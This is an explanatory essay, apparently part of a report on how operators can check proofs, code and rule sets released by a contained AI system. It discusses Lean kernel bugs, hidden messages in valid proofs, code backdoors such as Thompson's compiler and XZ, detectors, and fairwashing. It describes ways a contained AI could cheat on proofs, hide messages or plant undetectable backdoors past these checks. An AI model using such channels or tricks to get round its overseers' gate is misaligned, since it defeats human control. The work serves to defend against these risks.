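Claude wrote the con-leche kernel and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, so operators may hesitate to use it to check Claude's work. Their main protection is that Lean's official kernel has checked con-leche's proof. A fault could still come from the compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program, or from the software that supports it while it runs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. An invalid proof would have to exploit similar faults in two unrelated compilers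 to pass both.

The Riemann hypothesis gave these tools their largest public test. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the following results from the day of publication:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors and passed a replay through Lean's kernel.
- The theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Nanoda accepted the exported proof after about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.
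- A recent version of con-leche accepted it after 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads.
- Older versions of con-leche and con-ron, supplied with Lean, declined to give a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

The last result, "declined", means that a kernel neither accepted nor rejected the proof. Operators of a gate should decide in advance which kernels must do one or the other. Otherwise a contained system could write its proof so that the strictest kernels decline it.

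The computing power needed to check proofs is also becoming a problem. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB to compile it. De Moura warns that the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the largest projects. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and members of the community have proposed libraries of over a billion lines.

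### Mistaken statements

A perfect kernel can still approve the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives an example of a mistaken version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it without exploiting a soundness bug. Anyone who tried to prove it would discover the error right away.

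A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One small change to the arithmetic let the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and the pair had the right sum only for 6.

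Comparator could not have caught this, because it compares the proof with whatever the challenge file contains. Only a person who understands the mathematics can confirm that the challenge is right. That was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a short definition that experts had vetted: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

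Other statements are far longer once they include the definitions they depend on. At the time of Buzzard's post, stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean took over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of those definitions. If a contained system writes the definitions as well as the proof, the operators have not really approved the statement, even if its last line is short.

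The formal theorem may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper solved a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a hurried reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily think the paper's main theorem had been checked.

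Even when the written and formal theorems match, the written argument may differ from the formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. They also proved that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out faithful translations of particular papers. It also doesn't cast doubt on a theorem that the kernel has accepted. A paper released alongside a formal proof therefore needs its own review at the gate.

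### A bet on a false proof

In September 2026 two specialists in formal verification bet $256 on whether experts would be fooled within a year. The event they are betting on has to meet these conditions:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result.
- The proof passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining and discussing it.
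- It nevertheless takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, whether through a subtly wrong statement or a fault in Lean.

A researcher with about eight years' experience of formal methods has bet that this will happen. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and training by reward regularly produces models that cheat. The researcher expects models to keep getting better at cheating, and thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs by searching deliberately or came across some of them while cheating in training. The Collatz disproof only weakly supports this side of the bet because, by the researcher's own account, anyone who reviewed it could tell that it was a cheat.

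A programmer who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative disagreed. The programmer also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts will notice. They can look at a suspicious proof in many ways, and a fake is unlikely to look normal in all of them. For instance, Lean reports an error if somebody writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code. Code that changes how Lean works also tends to be conspicuous and easy to search for. The inert export file lets experts study a proof without running any of its author's code.

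The bet is still open. The programmer concedes that a small trick would be much harder to find in an enormous proof, and models can now write 100 million lines. The programmer also concedes that the argument barely applies to mistaken statements in the trusted file. These concessions have seemed more important since October, because verified kernels make kernel bugs harder to exploit but do not correct wrong statements.

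Even if the programmer's side wins, that should not give much reassurance to the people running a gate. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day because the theorem was famous and the files were public. A proof inside a company's containment might have only two reviewers, working to a deadline.

### What else a valid proof can carry

All these checks test only whether the theorem is true, so every existing kernel could accept a proof file that also carries a hidden message.

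A theorem that has one proof has infinitely many. An author can rename a lemma, reorder independent lemmas, use a longer argument or prove something that the theorem never uses, and Lean's kernel will still accept the proof. Lean's logic also has a rule, called proof irrelevance, under which any two proofs of the same statement count as equal. The kernel therefore does not detect a message encoded in the differences between valid proofs.

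Let N be the number of valid proof files that the gate would accept for a given theorem. If the author has k independent two-way choices that don't affect validity, then N ≥ 2^k, and the choice among the files can carry at least k bits. Without a limit on length, k can be as large as the author likes. If the gate accepts only files of at most L bits, there are fewer than 2^(L+1) of them, so

k ≤ log2 N < L + 1.

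The true figure depends on how much of the file the theorem determines, which is as hard to work out for a proof as for a program.

The Riemann proof shows how wide the range can be. Its main statement is a couple of lines long, but Sutherland gives the exported proof's size as 61.6 GB, or 7.7 GB compressed. If the gate accepted any valid proof that compressed to that size or less, the proof could carry at most about 62 billion bits of hidden information. For a low estimate, suppose each of the 175,187 files contained just one free two-way choice, such as which of two names to give a lemma. The files could then carry 175,187 bits, enough for nearly 22,000 characters of text. Nothing suggests that this proof contains a message, but the checks could not have found one.

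The theorem does not determine the length of the proof either. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists a shortened proof dated 25 November, five days after the original. A shorter proof usually leaves less room for hidden content, so a gate could reasonably require one. The contained system would still choose among many short proofs, unless the gate fixed a canonical form.

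An AI system may well read a message hidden in a long proof. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the Riemann argument with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. People who want to understand a proof of this size have little alternative to such help, and the assistants would read any instructions hidden in its names or comments before the people did.

The computer that builds the proof is another possible receiver. Buzzard put the Fermat code in a sandbox before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. Comparator's sandbox protects the gate's own machine, but not a mathematician who later downloads the source and builds it at home. Releasing only the export file removes this risk. It also removes the comments and layout, but keeps the names and the structure of the argument. People can check an export file, but they can hardly study it or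 build on it.

The safest course is to destroy the proof and release only the verdict, as with the theorem oracle. If the operators want the proof itself, they can have it rewritten and check the result automatically, which they can't do with prose. Aggressive paraphrasing damaged the facts in the loan summaries, and somebody had to read the summaries to discover this. With a formal proof, the gate can rename every lemma, delete whatever the theorem doesn't use, have a separate system rewrite the rest, and then run the kernels again. A rewrite that breaks the proof will fail this check, so the gate won't release an invalid proof. The choice of lemmas and the overall route of the argument may survive these changes. Mathematicians would object to losing them, because those are the parts they want to learn from.

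## Checking code

Unlike a proof, a program still acts after the gate has checked it, each time somebody runs it. The main worry with code is therefore a backdoor rather than a hidden message. A backdoor's trigger can be so rare that no ordinary test sets it off. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a million random numbers a second for a year has about a 1 in 585,000 chance of hitting it.

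### How malicious code got past reviewers

A compiler turns source code, which people write and read, into an executable, which a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler can add a backdoor that appears in no source code. He altered a compiler so that it put a second password, known to him, into the login program of the Unix operating system. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made the compiler put the same alterations into every new version of itself, and then deleted them from the source code. A reviewer could then read all the source code of both programs without finding the backdoor.

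Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, a small mistake exposed his compiler. The executable grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and a colleague noticed.

Reviewers can also read malicious code without noticing that it is malicious. The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers for code that looked as clear and innocent as possible but did something else, such as miscounting votes or leaking information to an eavesdropper. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, studied 40 entries to an earlier contest, held in 2004, for programs that miscounted votes while seeming to count them correctly. Some miscounted only on election day. The organisers, who knew that the programs were malicious, had published an explanation of each entry, but Wheeler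 found four of the explanations wrong, misleading or incomplete.

The best-known recent case is XZ Utils, a compression package that many other programs use. On 29 March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in it that weakened the login security of some Linux systems. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one part was only in the release packages, so people who read the project's public repository could not have seen it. Most of the rest was in the repository, scrambled inside files that looked like test data. Freund thought the contributor who had added those files was probably involved.

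Andres Freund, who discovered the xz backdoor and says he is not a security researcher, was trying to reduce background activity on a machine for speed measurements when he noticed the login program using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a memory-checking tool gave odd errors. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences".

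People discovered the backdoors in Thompson's compiler and XZ through side effects that a more careful author might have avoided. These cases can't show how often reviewers catch backdoors, because nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

### Reading and testing

Ordinary programming tools catch many tricks that deceive the eye. Wheeler chose five simple checks for the vote-counting programs:

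- a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs
- tight limits on macros, which can change the meaning of later code
- a ban on names that readers could confuse with numbers
- formatting and colouring that expose code hidden in comments
- compiler warnings

At least one of these checks caught 30 of the 40 programs. Wheeler thought that reviewers would find another six suspicious, for example because of their strange layout. One more was missed only because of a bug in the compiler's warnings. The other three would probably have got through.

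The result is encouraging but overstates how well the checks work, because Wheeler chose them after studying the same programs. He also ran only the compiler warnings, and inferred what the memory tool should find from how it works. An AI system that knows the checks can avoid the tricks they catch. But a gate can refuse any code that is hard to follow, which most reviewers can't, and it can put everything into canonical form before anyone reads it.

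Some tricks take specialist knowledge to catch. Many winners of a similar contest for cryptographic code exploited weaknesses in the cryptography itself, which a good general programmer could easily miss. Wheeler found that malicious code became easier to spot with practice, so he suggests training reviewers on known examples.

Testing works well against programs that are always wrong. Good tests could have exposed every vote counter that cheated regardless of the date, but they would have missed one that cheated only on election day unless somebody had set the clock to that day. Testers can also list the lines of code that no test has run. These often include code that waits for a trigger, so the gate can require the author to supply a test for each line or delete it. However, even if tests run every line, a program can still misbehave on a value nobody tried.

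### Automated review

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a detector that looks for backdoors in new versions of existing software. Lily relies on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and modifies them further, so it explores the program much faster than it would by trying inputs at random.

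For each input, Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if the new version makes an unusual combination of requests that the old version did not make for the same input. A legitimate new feature usually passes, because Lily also learns what is normal from the new version. Each check takes about ten minutes. After an alarm, Lily points to fewer than a dozen lines for a person to inspect, even if the release changes millions.

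AI models can also search for backdoors. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports how well 26 models did with only the executable, which is much harder to follow than source code. Each model had to find the backdoor and say where it was.

| Detector | Material | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily (2026) | Single changes to a program | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily (2026) | Whole releases | 83% | 4.3% |
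| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Executables | 21% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest setting (December 2025) | Executables | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Executables | 49% | 17% |

These figures come from small samples. Lily's 90 per cent is based on 13 backdoored changes, and Quesma's benchmark has 33 tasks. The models in the table are also older than the ones that found bugs in Lean in the summer of 2026, so current models may do better.

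The chance that a flagged release has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. If 1 release in 1,000 had one, then at Lily's rates for whole releases, about 43 of the 999 safe releases would set off an alarm, and a flagged release would have only a 2 per cent chance of being bad. If half of all releases had backdoors, a flagged release would have a 95 per cent chance of being bad, but one that passed would still have a 15 per cent chance. The operators of a contained AI system don't know which case applies. They can tolerate more false alarms than a busy software project can, but they shouldn't clear a release just because it didn't set off an alarm.

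To work as a gate, Lily also needs an older version of the program for comparison, and a contained system's first program has none. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a separate, more extensive audit for code that is already in place, and Lily for later updates. Lily can also miss harmful changes that don't alter the kinds of request a program makes. For example, a vote counter that prints the wrong total may make exactly the same kinds of request as a correct one. Kokkonis and colleagues estimate that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, on the programs PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, but their list does not include XZ Utils.

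AI reviewers can also find a backdoor and then dismiss it as normal code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 found a planted backdoor in a network program and identified that it ran commands. The model treated this as one of the program's normal functions and never checked where the commands came from. The researchers had not tried hard to hide the backdoor. In tests with clean programs, models raised false alarms 28 per cent of the time. The researchers think a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001 per cent.

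### From source code to executable

A gate can avoid some of this difficulty by accepting only source code and compiling it itself, so that reviewers read the same source that goes into the finished program. Reproducible builds let people outside confirm that the released executable came from that source. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the date, so that the same source and tools always give the same executable, bit for bit. Several people then build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If somebody has tampered with one machine's build, its file will differ from the others.

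This also limits hidden information. When fixed tools determine the executable completely from the source, the executable cannot carry more than the source does.

Reproducible builds show only that everyone got the same result. If every builder had started from the XZ release package, they could all have produced the same backdoored file. To detect the backdoor, they would have had to compare the package with the public repository and find the part that was only in the package. Similarly, if every builder used Thompson's compiler, their identical login programs would all accept his password.

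Wheeler (2006), in *Countering Trusting Trust*, offers diverse double-compiling as a solution to Thompson's attack. Suppose the operators have the source code of a compiler and an executable that supposedly came from compiling that source with the same compiler. They don't trust the executable, so they check it in three steps:

1. They compile the source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should translate programs in the way the source prescribes, although its own machine code will differ from that of the suspect executable.
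2. They use this result to compile the same source again.
3. They compare the new executable with the suspect one.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, the two files should be identical, because the same source was translated the same way both times. A backdoor like Thompson's would be in the suspect file but not in the new one. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it does not contain a matching backdoor. The build must also be reproducible, or the files will differ for reasons unrelated to tampering.

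A match in diverse double-compiling shows that the executable corresponds to its source, so a backdoor written openly in the source would pass. The comparison also doesn't check the layers beneath the compiler, such as the code built into a processor, where Thompson expected backdoors to be hardest to find. A gate that already has trusted compilers needs this method mainly when the contained system has written a compiler or another tool that builds software.

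### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification does not depend on setting off the trigger. It proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a non-empty list a. The specification says that the result m must be in the list and that no number in the list may exceed it:

m ∈ a, and a[i] ≤ m for every position i.

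If a backdoor changed the answer for even one list in a trillion, the program would not meet the specification. Nobody could prove otherwise without exploiting a fault in the verifier, such as the kernel bugs in Lean.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into three parts: the code that runs, the specification and the proof. It compares three systems: Dafny, Verus (for the programming language Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver to find much of the proof, and the program's author adds hints where the solver needs them. In Lean, the program's author builds the proof with a series of commands. As with a theorem, the operators should write or at least approve the specification, and the contained system can supply the code and the proof.

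Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, gave success rates for this arrangement, in which a person writes the specification and an AI system writes the code and proof. He also reported that AI systems could prove existing code correct 96 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96 per cent figure includes every program that at least one of several models could prove correct, and the best single model reached about 89 per cent. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reported the newest figures, from November 2026, for a harder task in which an AI pipeline also wrote the specification.

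| Reported | System | What the AI wrote | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Dafny | Code and proof | 82% |
| November 2025 | Rust | Code and proof | 44% |
| November 2025 | Lean | Code and proof | 27% |
| May 2026 | Dafny | Missing parts of proofs, best single model | 89% |
| November 2026 | Rust | Specification, code and proof | 7.8% |

The last figure comes from a different task, so it doesn't mean that AI systems got worse. Vempaty and colleagues cite earlier published results on that task that were lower still, at 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 per cent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7. The three figures from November 2025 are a year old, and Tegmark expected them to improve soon.

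If the system can't prove that its program meets the specification, the operators can refuse the program, so a low success rate mainly means that fewer programs are released. The operators should worry more about a proof that succeeds because the specification requires too little.

### What the proof leaves out

Suppose the operators want a program that finds the largest number in a list, but their specification says only that the result must be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 would pass verification, because a verifier checks the program only against the specification.

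Vempaty and colleagues showed that a high acceptance rate can be misleading. They ran an existing method for writing verified code with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple programming problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the results. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no condition on their output, so Dafny had checked only more basic properties, such as whether the program eventually stops. Only 1.9 per cent had an output condition that referred to a definition in the separate specification. Looking for such a reference is a simple check that can reject a good condition written directly into the code, so the other 98.1 per cent were not necessarily all worthless.

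A specification can be wrong even when a program is linked to it. In Vempaty and colleagues' pipeline, every accepted program had such a link, yet 11 per cent failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 15 per cent on another. A gate should therefore test verified programs too. In its evaluation, *AxDafny* (2026) translates programs that pass Dafny into Python, where they must also pass ordinary tests within a time limit.

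Another safeguard is to check that the proof fails when somebody breaks it on purpose. Moon and Varshney did this when an AI pipeline wrote the specification for the software around an AI agent. They also hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules, so that it could not just describe what the code already did. In a comparison run where the model could see the code, it left one field of a template blank because the field did not fit the program. The safety rule about that field then had nothing to apply to, so it was automatically true, and the proof still passed every check.

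A strong specification also stops somewhere. In an experiment from April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. One of its main theorems says that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original:

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

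The tester removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and told it to look for bugs. In about 19 hours, Claude ran the library on more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, an impressive result for a type of software with a long history of them. It found two bugs elsewhere. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs. The other was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which a malformed file could crash. Nobody had proved anything about that part.

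These were accidents, but a contained system could put a backdoor in the same places. The theorem is also too weak on its own. It would hold for a pair of functions that left the data unchanged. It would also hold for a compressor that chose among several valid compressed versions of a file, and that choice could carry a message. A specification for a gate therefore has to limit what a program may do, as well as state what it must achieve.

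Sellers and users of verified software can disagree about which parts of it are verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in three of CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had found any bugs in the verified code. These statements could both be true if the vulnerabilities were in code the proofs did not cover, so operators should ask for a list of what the proofs leave out.

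Despite these gaps, verification has held up well under attack. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, one of which was a helicopter with people on board. The difficulty was the amount of work the proofs required, which grows quickly with the size of a system.

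Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that aims to use AI to reduce this cost. The original plan, from 2024, was also to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that check its output against mathematical guarantees. By May 2026, ARIA thought timely international agreement less likely and shifted its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Because AI had advanced faster than expected, it also moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to focus on checking specifications and assumptions, so some of the funding is for tools that help them do this.

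### Proofs that travel with the program

A receiver can also check proofs outside the gate. In proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s, the sender supplies a program with a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or how it arrived. If someone alters the program on the way, the proof no longer fits it, unless the altered version still obeys the rules.

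Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend this from programs to individual answers. In their proof-carrying output, an authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always check. An answer y to an input x complies if

φ(x, y) = 1.

An AI system that calculates somebody's tax, for instance, gives the amount along with a proof that it follows from the person's documents and the tax rules. Before acting on the answer, the user has independent software check the proof and makes a tamper-evident record of the question, rule, answer, proof, time and checker version. The proof stays private unless there is an audit. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving vehicles and recommendations.

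An AI system can hide a message in its choice among many acceptable recommendations, but not in a tax figure when only one figure complies with the rule. The proof may also contain choices that could carry a message, though an outside reader sees them only in an audit. Avni and colleagues exclude free prose from their method. They also treat the correctness of the rule and the authenticity of the input as separate problems, so a compliant answer based on forged documents would pass.

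### Limits at run time

Some backdoors will probably get through all these checks, so it matters what a program can access when it runs. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, concluded from Thompson's lecture that important systems need independent limits on what they can do, because nobody should assume they are trustworthy.

The simplest such limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A payroll program without network access cannot send staff records to another machine, whatever trigger its author chose. But it can still pay the wrong people, because its task requires the ability to make payments, and it can damage any file it is allowed to change.

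Least privilege works best when it separates the parts of a program. The XZ backdoor attacked OpenSSH, login software that did not use XZ directly. Several Linux distributions had added a feature to OpenSSH that depended on another library, which depended on XZ. XZ's compression code therefore ran inside the login software, where it could interfere with checks unrelated to compression. Restricting the login software as a whole would not have separated XZ's code from those checks.

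Information-flow rules control where data may go after a program has read it. The strictest is noninterference, under which secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. For a program P without randomness, this means that for every public input p and any two secrets s and s′,

P(p, s) = P(p, s′),

where P(p, s) is the public part of the output. Someone who sees only the public output then learns 0 bits about the secret. If the payroll program meets this condition and treats salaries as secret, no trigger can make it reveal them in its public output.

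Noninterference is often too strict in practice. A program that checks passwords has to reveal whether a guess was right, which depends on the secret password. Most useful systems therefore allow some exceptions, as Microsoft's FIDES does when it lets an untrusted email influence an agent by one bit. The usual definition of noninterference also ignores timing. Noninterference protects only the secrets a program reads while it runs. A contained system could have written a secret of its own into the program's text, which noninterference would treat as public. Noninterference also doesn't stop a backdoor from deleting files or giving wrong answers.

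Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, proves that the software around an AI system enforces its limits whatever action the AI chooses. In their example, an agent can read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take only a fixed number of steps. A backdoor could still misuse a permitted action, such as by reading the wrong file in the permitted folder.

The guarantee assumes that the surrounding software controls every route to the outside world. Moon and Varshney state that direct calls from Python code fall outside their theorem, so the proof does not protect someone who runs an AI-written program directly on a laptop. The policy can also be wrong. Moon and Varshney recommend adding an ordinary sandbox underneath to limit the damage from bugs or from code that gets around the interface. But sandboxes also rely on software that nobody has fully verified.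 They cite a Linux kernel flaw, disclosed in 2026, that for nearly a decade had given programs a way to gain extra privileges.

The operators can impose any of these limits on their own machines, but a customer who downloads the released program may run it with full access. If the program is safe only with restrictions, the gate has to keep it on machines where somebody enforces them.

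## Checking a rule set or a small trained model

Some artifacts make decisions, such as whether a bank should grant a loan. A contained AI system can supply the decision method as a short set of rules or as a trained network, and rules are much easier to check. A rule list is a series of if-then rules with a default at the end, and the first rule that applies settles the case. A bank might use this one:

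1. If the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has a steady job, accept.
3. Otherwise, if somebody guarantees the loan, accept.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

A decision tree is similar, but each answer can lead to a different next question. Rule lists and small trees seem the safest artifacts to release, because a loan officer can read them and a computer can test them on every possible input.

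### Testing every case

The bank's list uses three yes-or-no inputs, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of applicant. It accepts three and refuses five. Ten inputs would give 1,024 cases, which a computer can run in a moment. A backdoor that accepted one odd combination of answers would have to appear among those results, whereas a year of random testing can miss a 64-bit trigger in a program.

Each extra input doubles the number of cases. Fifty inputs give about 10^15 cases, which would take nearly 36 years to check at a million a second. The gate then needs a solver, a program that searches for an input breaking a stated requirement and rules out large groups of inputs at once. If the bank's list received 50 inputs but still used only three, eight groups would cover every applicant. Long rules with many combined conditions can make the search much slower.

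A full test shows what the rules do, but somebody still has to specify what the rules should do. The operators can state some requirements in advance, for example that having a guarantor never turns an acceptance into a refusal. They usually can't state the right decision for every applicant, so they judge the rules by how well they fit past cases. Many rule sets may fit those cases about equally well.

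### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call the collection of almost equally good models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, listed every member of this set for small decision trees. They scored each tree t by

Obj(t) = error(t) + λH(t),

where error(t) is the share of past cases the tree gets wrong, H(t) is its number of end points, or leaves, and λ is a penalty for each leaf. If t* is the best tree, the Rashomon set contains every tree with

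Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) Obj(t*).

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree has five leaves and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Its score is 0.25, so with ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.275. A five-leaf tree that is wrong 22 per cent of the time and an eight-leaf tree that is wrong 19 per cent of the time both score 0.27, so both belong to the set.

With ten yes-or-no inputs and at most four questions in a row, there are more than 9 × 10^20 possible trees. The researchers' program, TreeFARMS, avoids building most of them by dropping any partly built tree whose best possible completion would still miss the limit. On one standard dataset it found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees at random found only 488 different ones in that time, so sampling is a very poor way to estimate how many good trees exist.

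On data about whether offenders in Florida reoffended, a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15 per cent gave 10^12 trees. If a gate would accept any of them, the choice could carry about 40 bits (log2 10^12). Some of the trees may make identical decisions and differ only in the order of their questions, and converting the trees to canonical form would merge those. The others are readable and nearly as accurate as the best tree, but they treat some people differently. A contained system could choose one because it favours a particular group, and checking the tree's accuracy or reading its rules would not reveal that reason.

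The full set does help reviewers ask better questions. Xin and colleagues measured how much each good tree relied on each input. When the task was to predict who would accept a coupon for a bar, two inputs about how often people went to bars were important in every good tree, so a system could hardly have built a good tree without them. If an input matters in only some of the good trees, the system could have built one that didn't rely on it, and reviewers can ask why it is there.

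For problems this small, the operators could also remove the system's choice of tree by accepting only the best-scoring one and breaking ties with a fixed rule. But existing software can find that tree without the contained system's help.

### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how somebody can exploit this freedom to make an unfair model look fair. They imagined a company whose complicated model treats two groups differently. When people complain, the company shows them a simple rule list that supposedly explains the model's decisions. The researchers wrote software that produces many such lists, from which the company can pick a flattering one.

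They tested it on random forests, which are models made of many decision trees that vote. One predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted reoffending in Florida. "Unfairness" was the gap between two groups, by sex in the first case and race in the second, in how often the model predicted a given outcome:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|,

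where ŷ is the prediction and s is the person's group. From the lists that at least halved this gap, the researchers chose the one that agreed with the model most often.

| Data | Agreement with the model | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

An auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence also gave misleading results. It ranked sex second in the income model but last in the rule list, and race fifth in the reoffending model but 13th in the rule list.

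Explanations for individuals were even easier to manipulate. The researchers looked at 2,634 women whom the income model had put in the lower bracket and whose close neighbours in the data showed a clear gap between the sexes. For each woman, the software found a rule list that gave the same result as the model and had an unfairness of zero among those neighbours.

The reoffending list gave a different answer from its model in a quarter of cases, which an auditor with access to the decisions might well notice. The income list is more worrying because it differed from its model in only 9 per cent of cases, and an honest summary of a complicated model could differ as often. The first experiments suggested that a misleading list fitted new people slightly less well than the people it was made for. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that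 such lists can also justify later unfair decisions and can transfer to other models. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice. As a precaution, they suggested computing the whole range of unfairness among the explanations that agree closely with a model.

If the bank runs the rule list itself, a full test at the gate covers every decision the bank will make. If the rules only summarise a network, the operators still have to check the network.

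### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, and no single weight corresponds to a readable rule. Testing every input is also impossible. For example, a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 2^6,272 possible versions.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that trained models can contain some backdoors that no practical test can detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. A contained system that trains a model for its operators is in the same position as the company.

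A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient detector can tell a model containing it from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Hopper and colleagues used the same standard for hidden messages. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so the limit applies to AI reviewers as much as to human ones.

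The theorem has two versions:

- **The detector can only put questions to the model.** Any model can have an undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.
- **The detector sees everything, including the weights and the training data.** Here the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other depends on the difficulty of finding a tightly connected group hidden in a random network.

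Nobody has proved these assumptions, and the second version does not cover most modern networks. The result is still a serious warning. The trainer in the proof uses the prescribed method on the prescribed data and controls only the random numbers, so an audit of the training program and the data would find nothing wrong.

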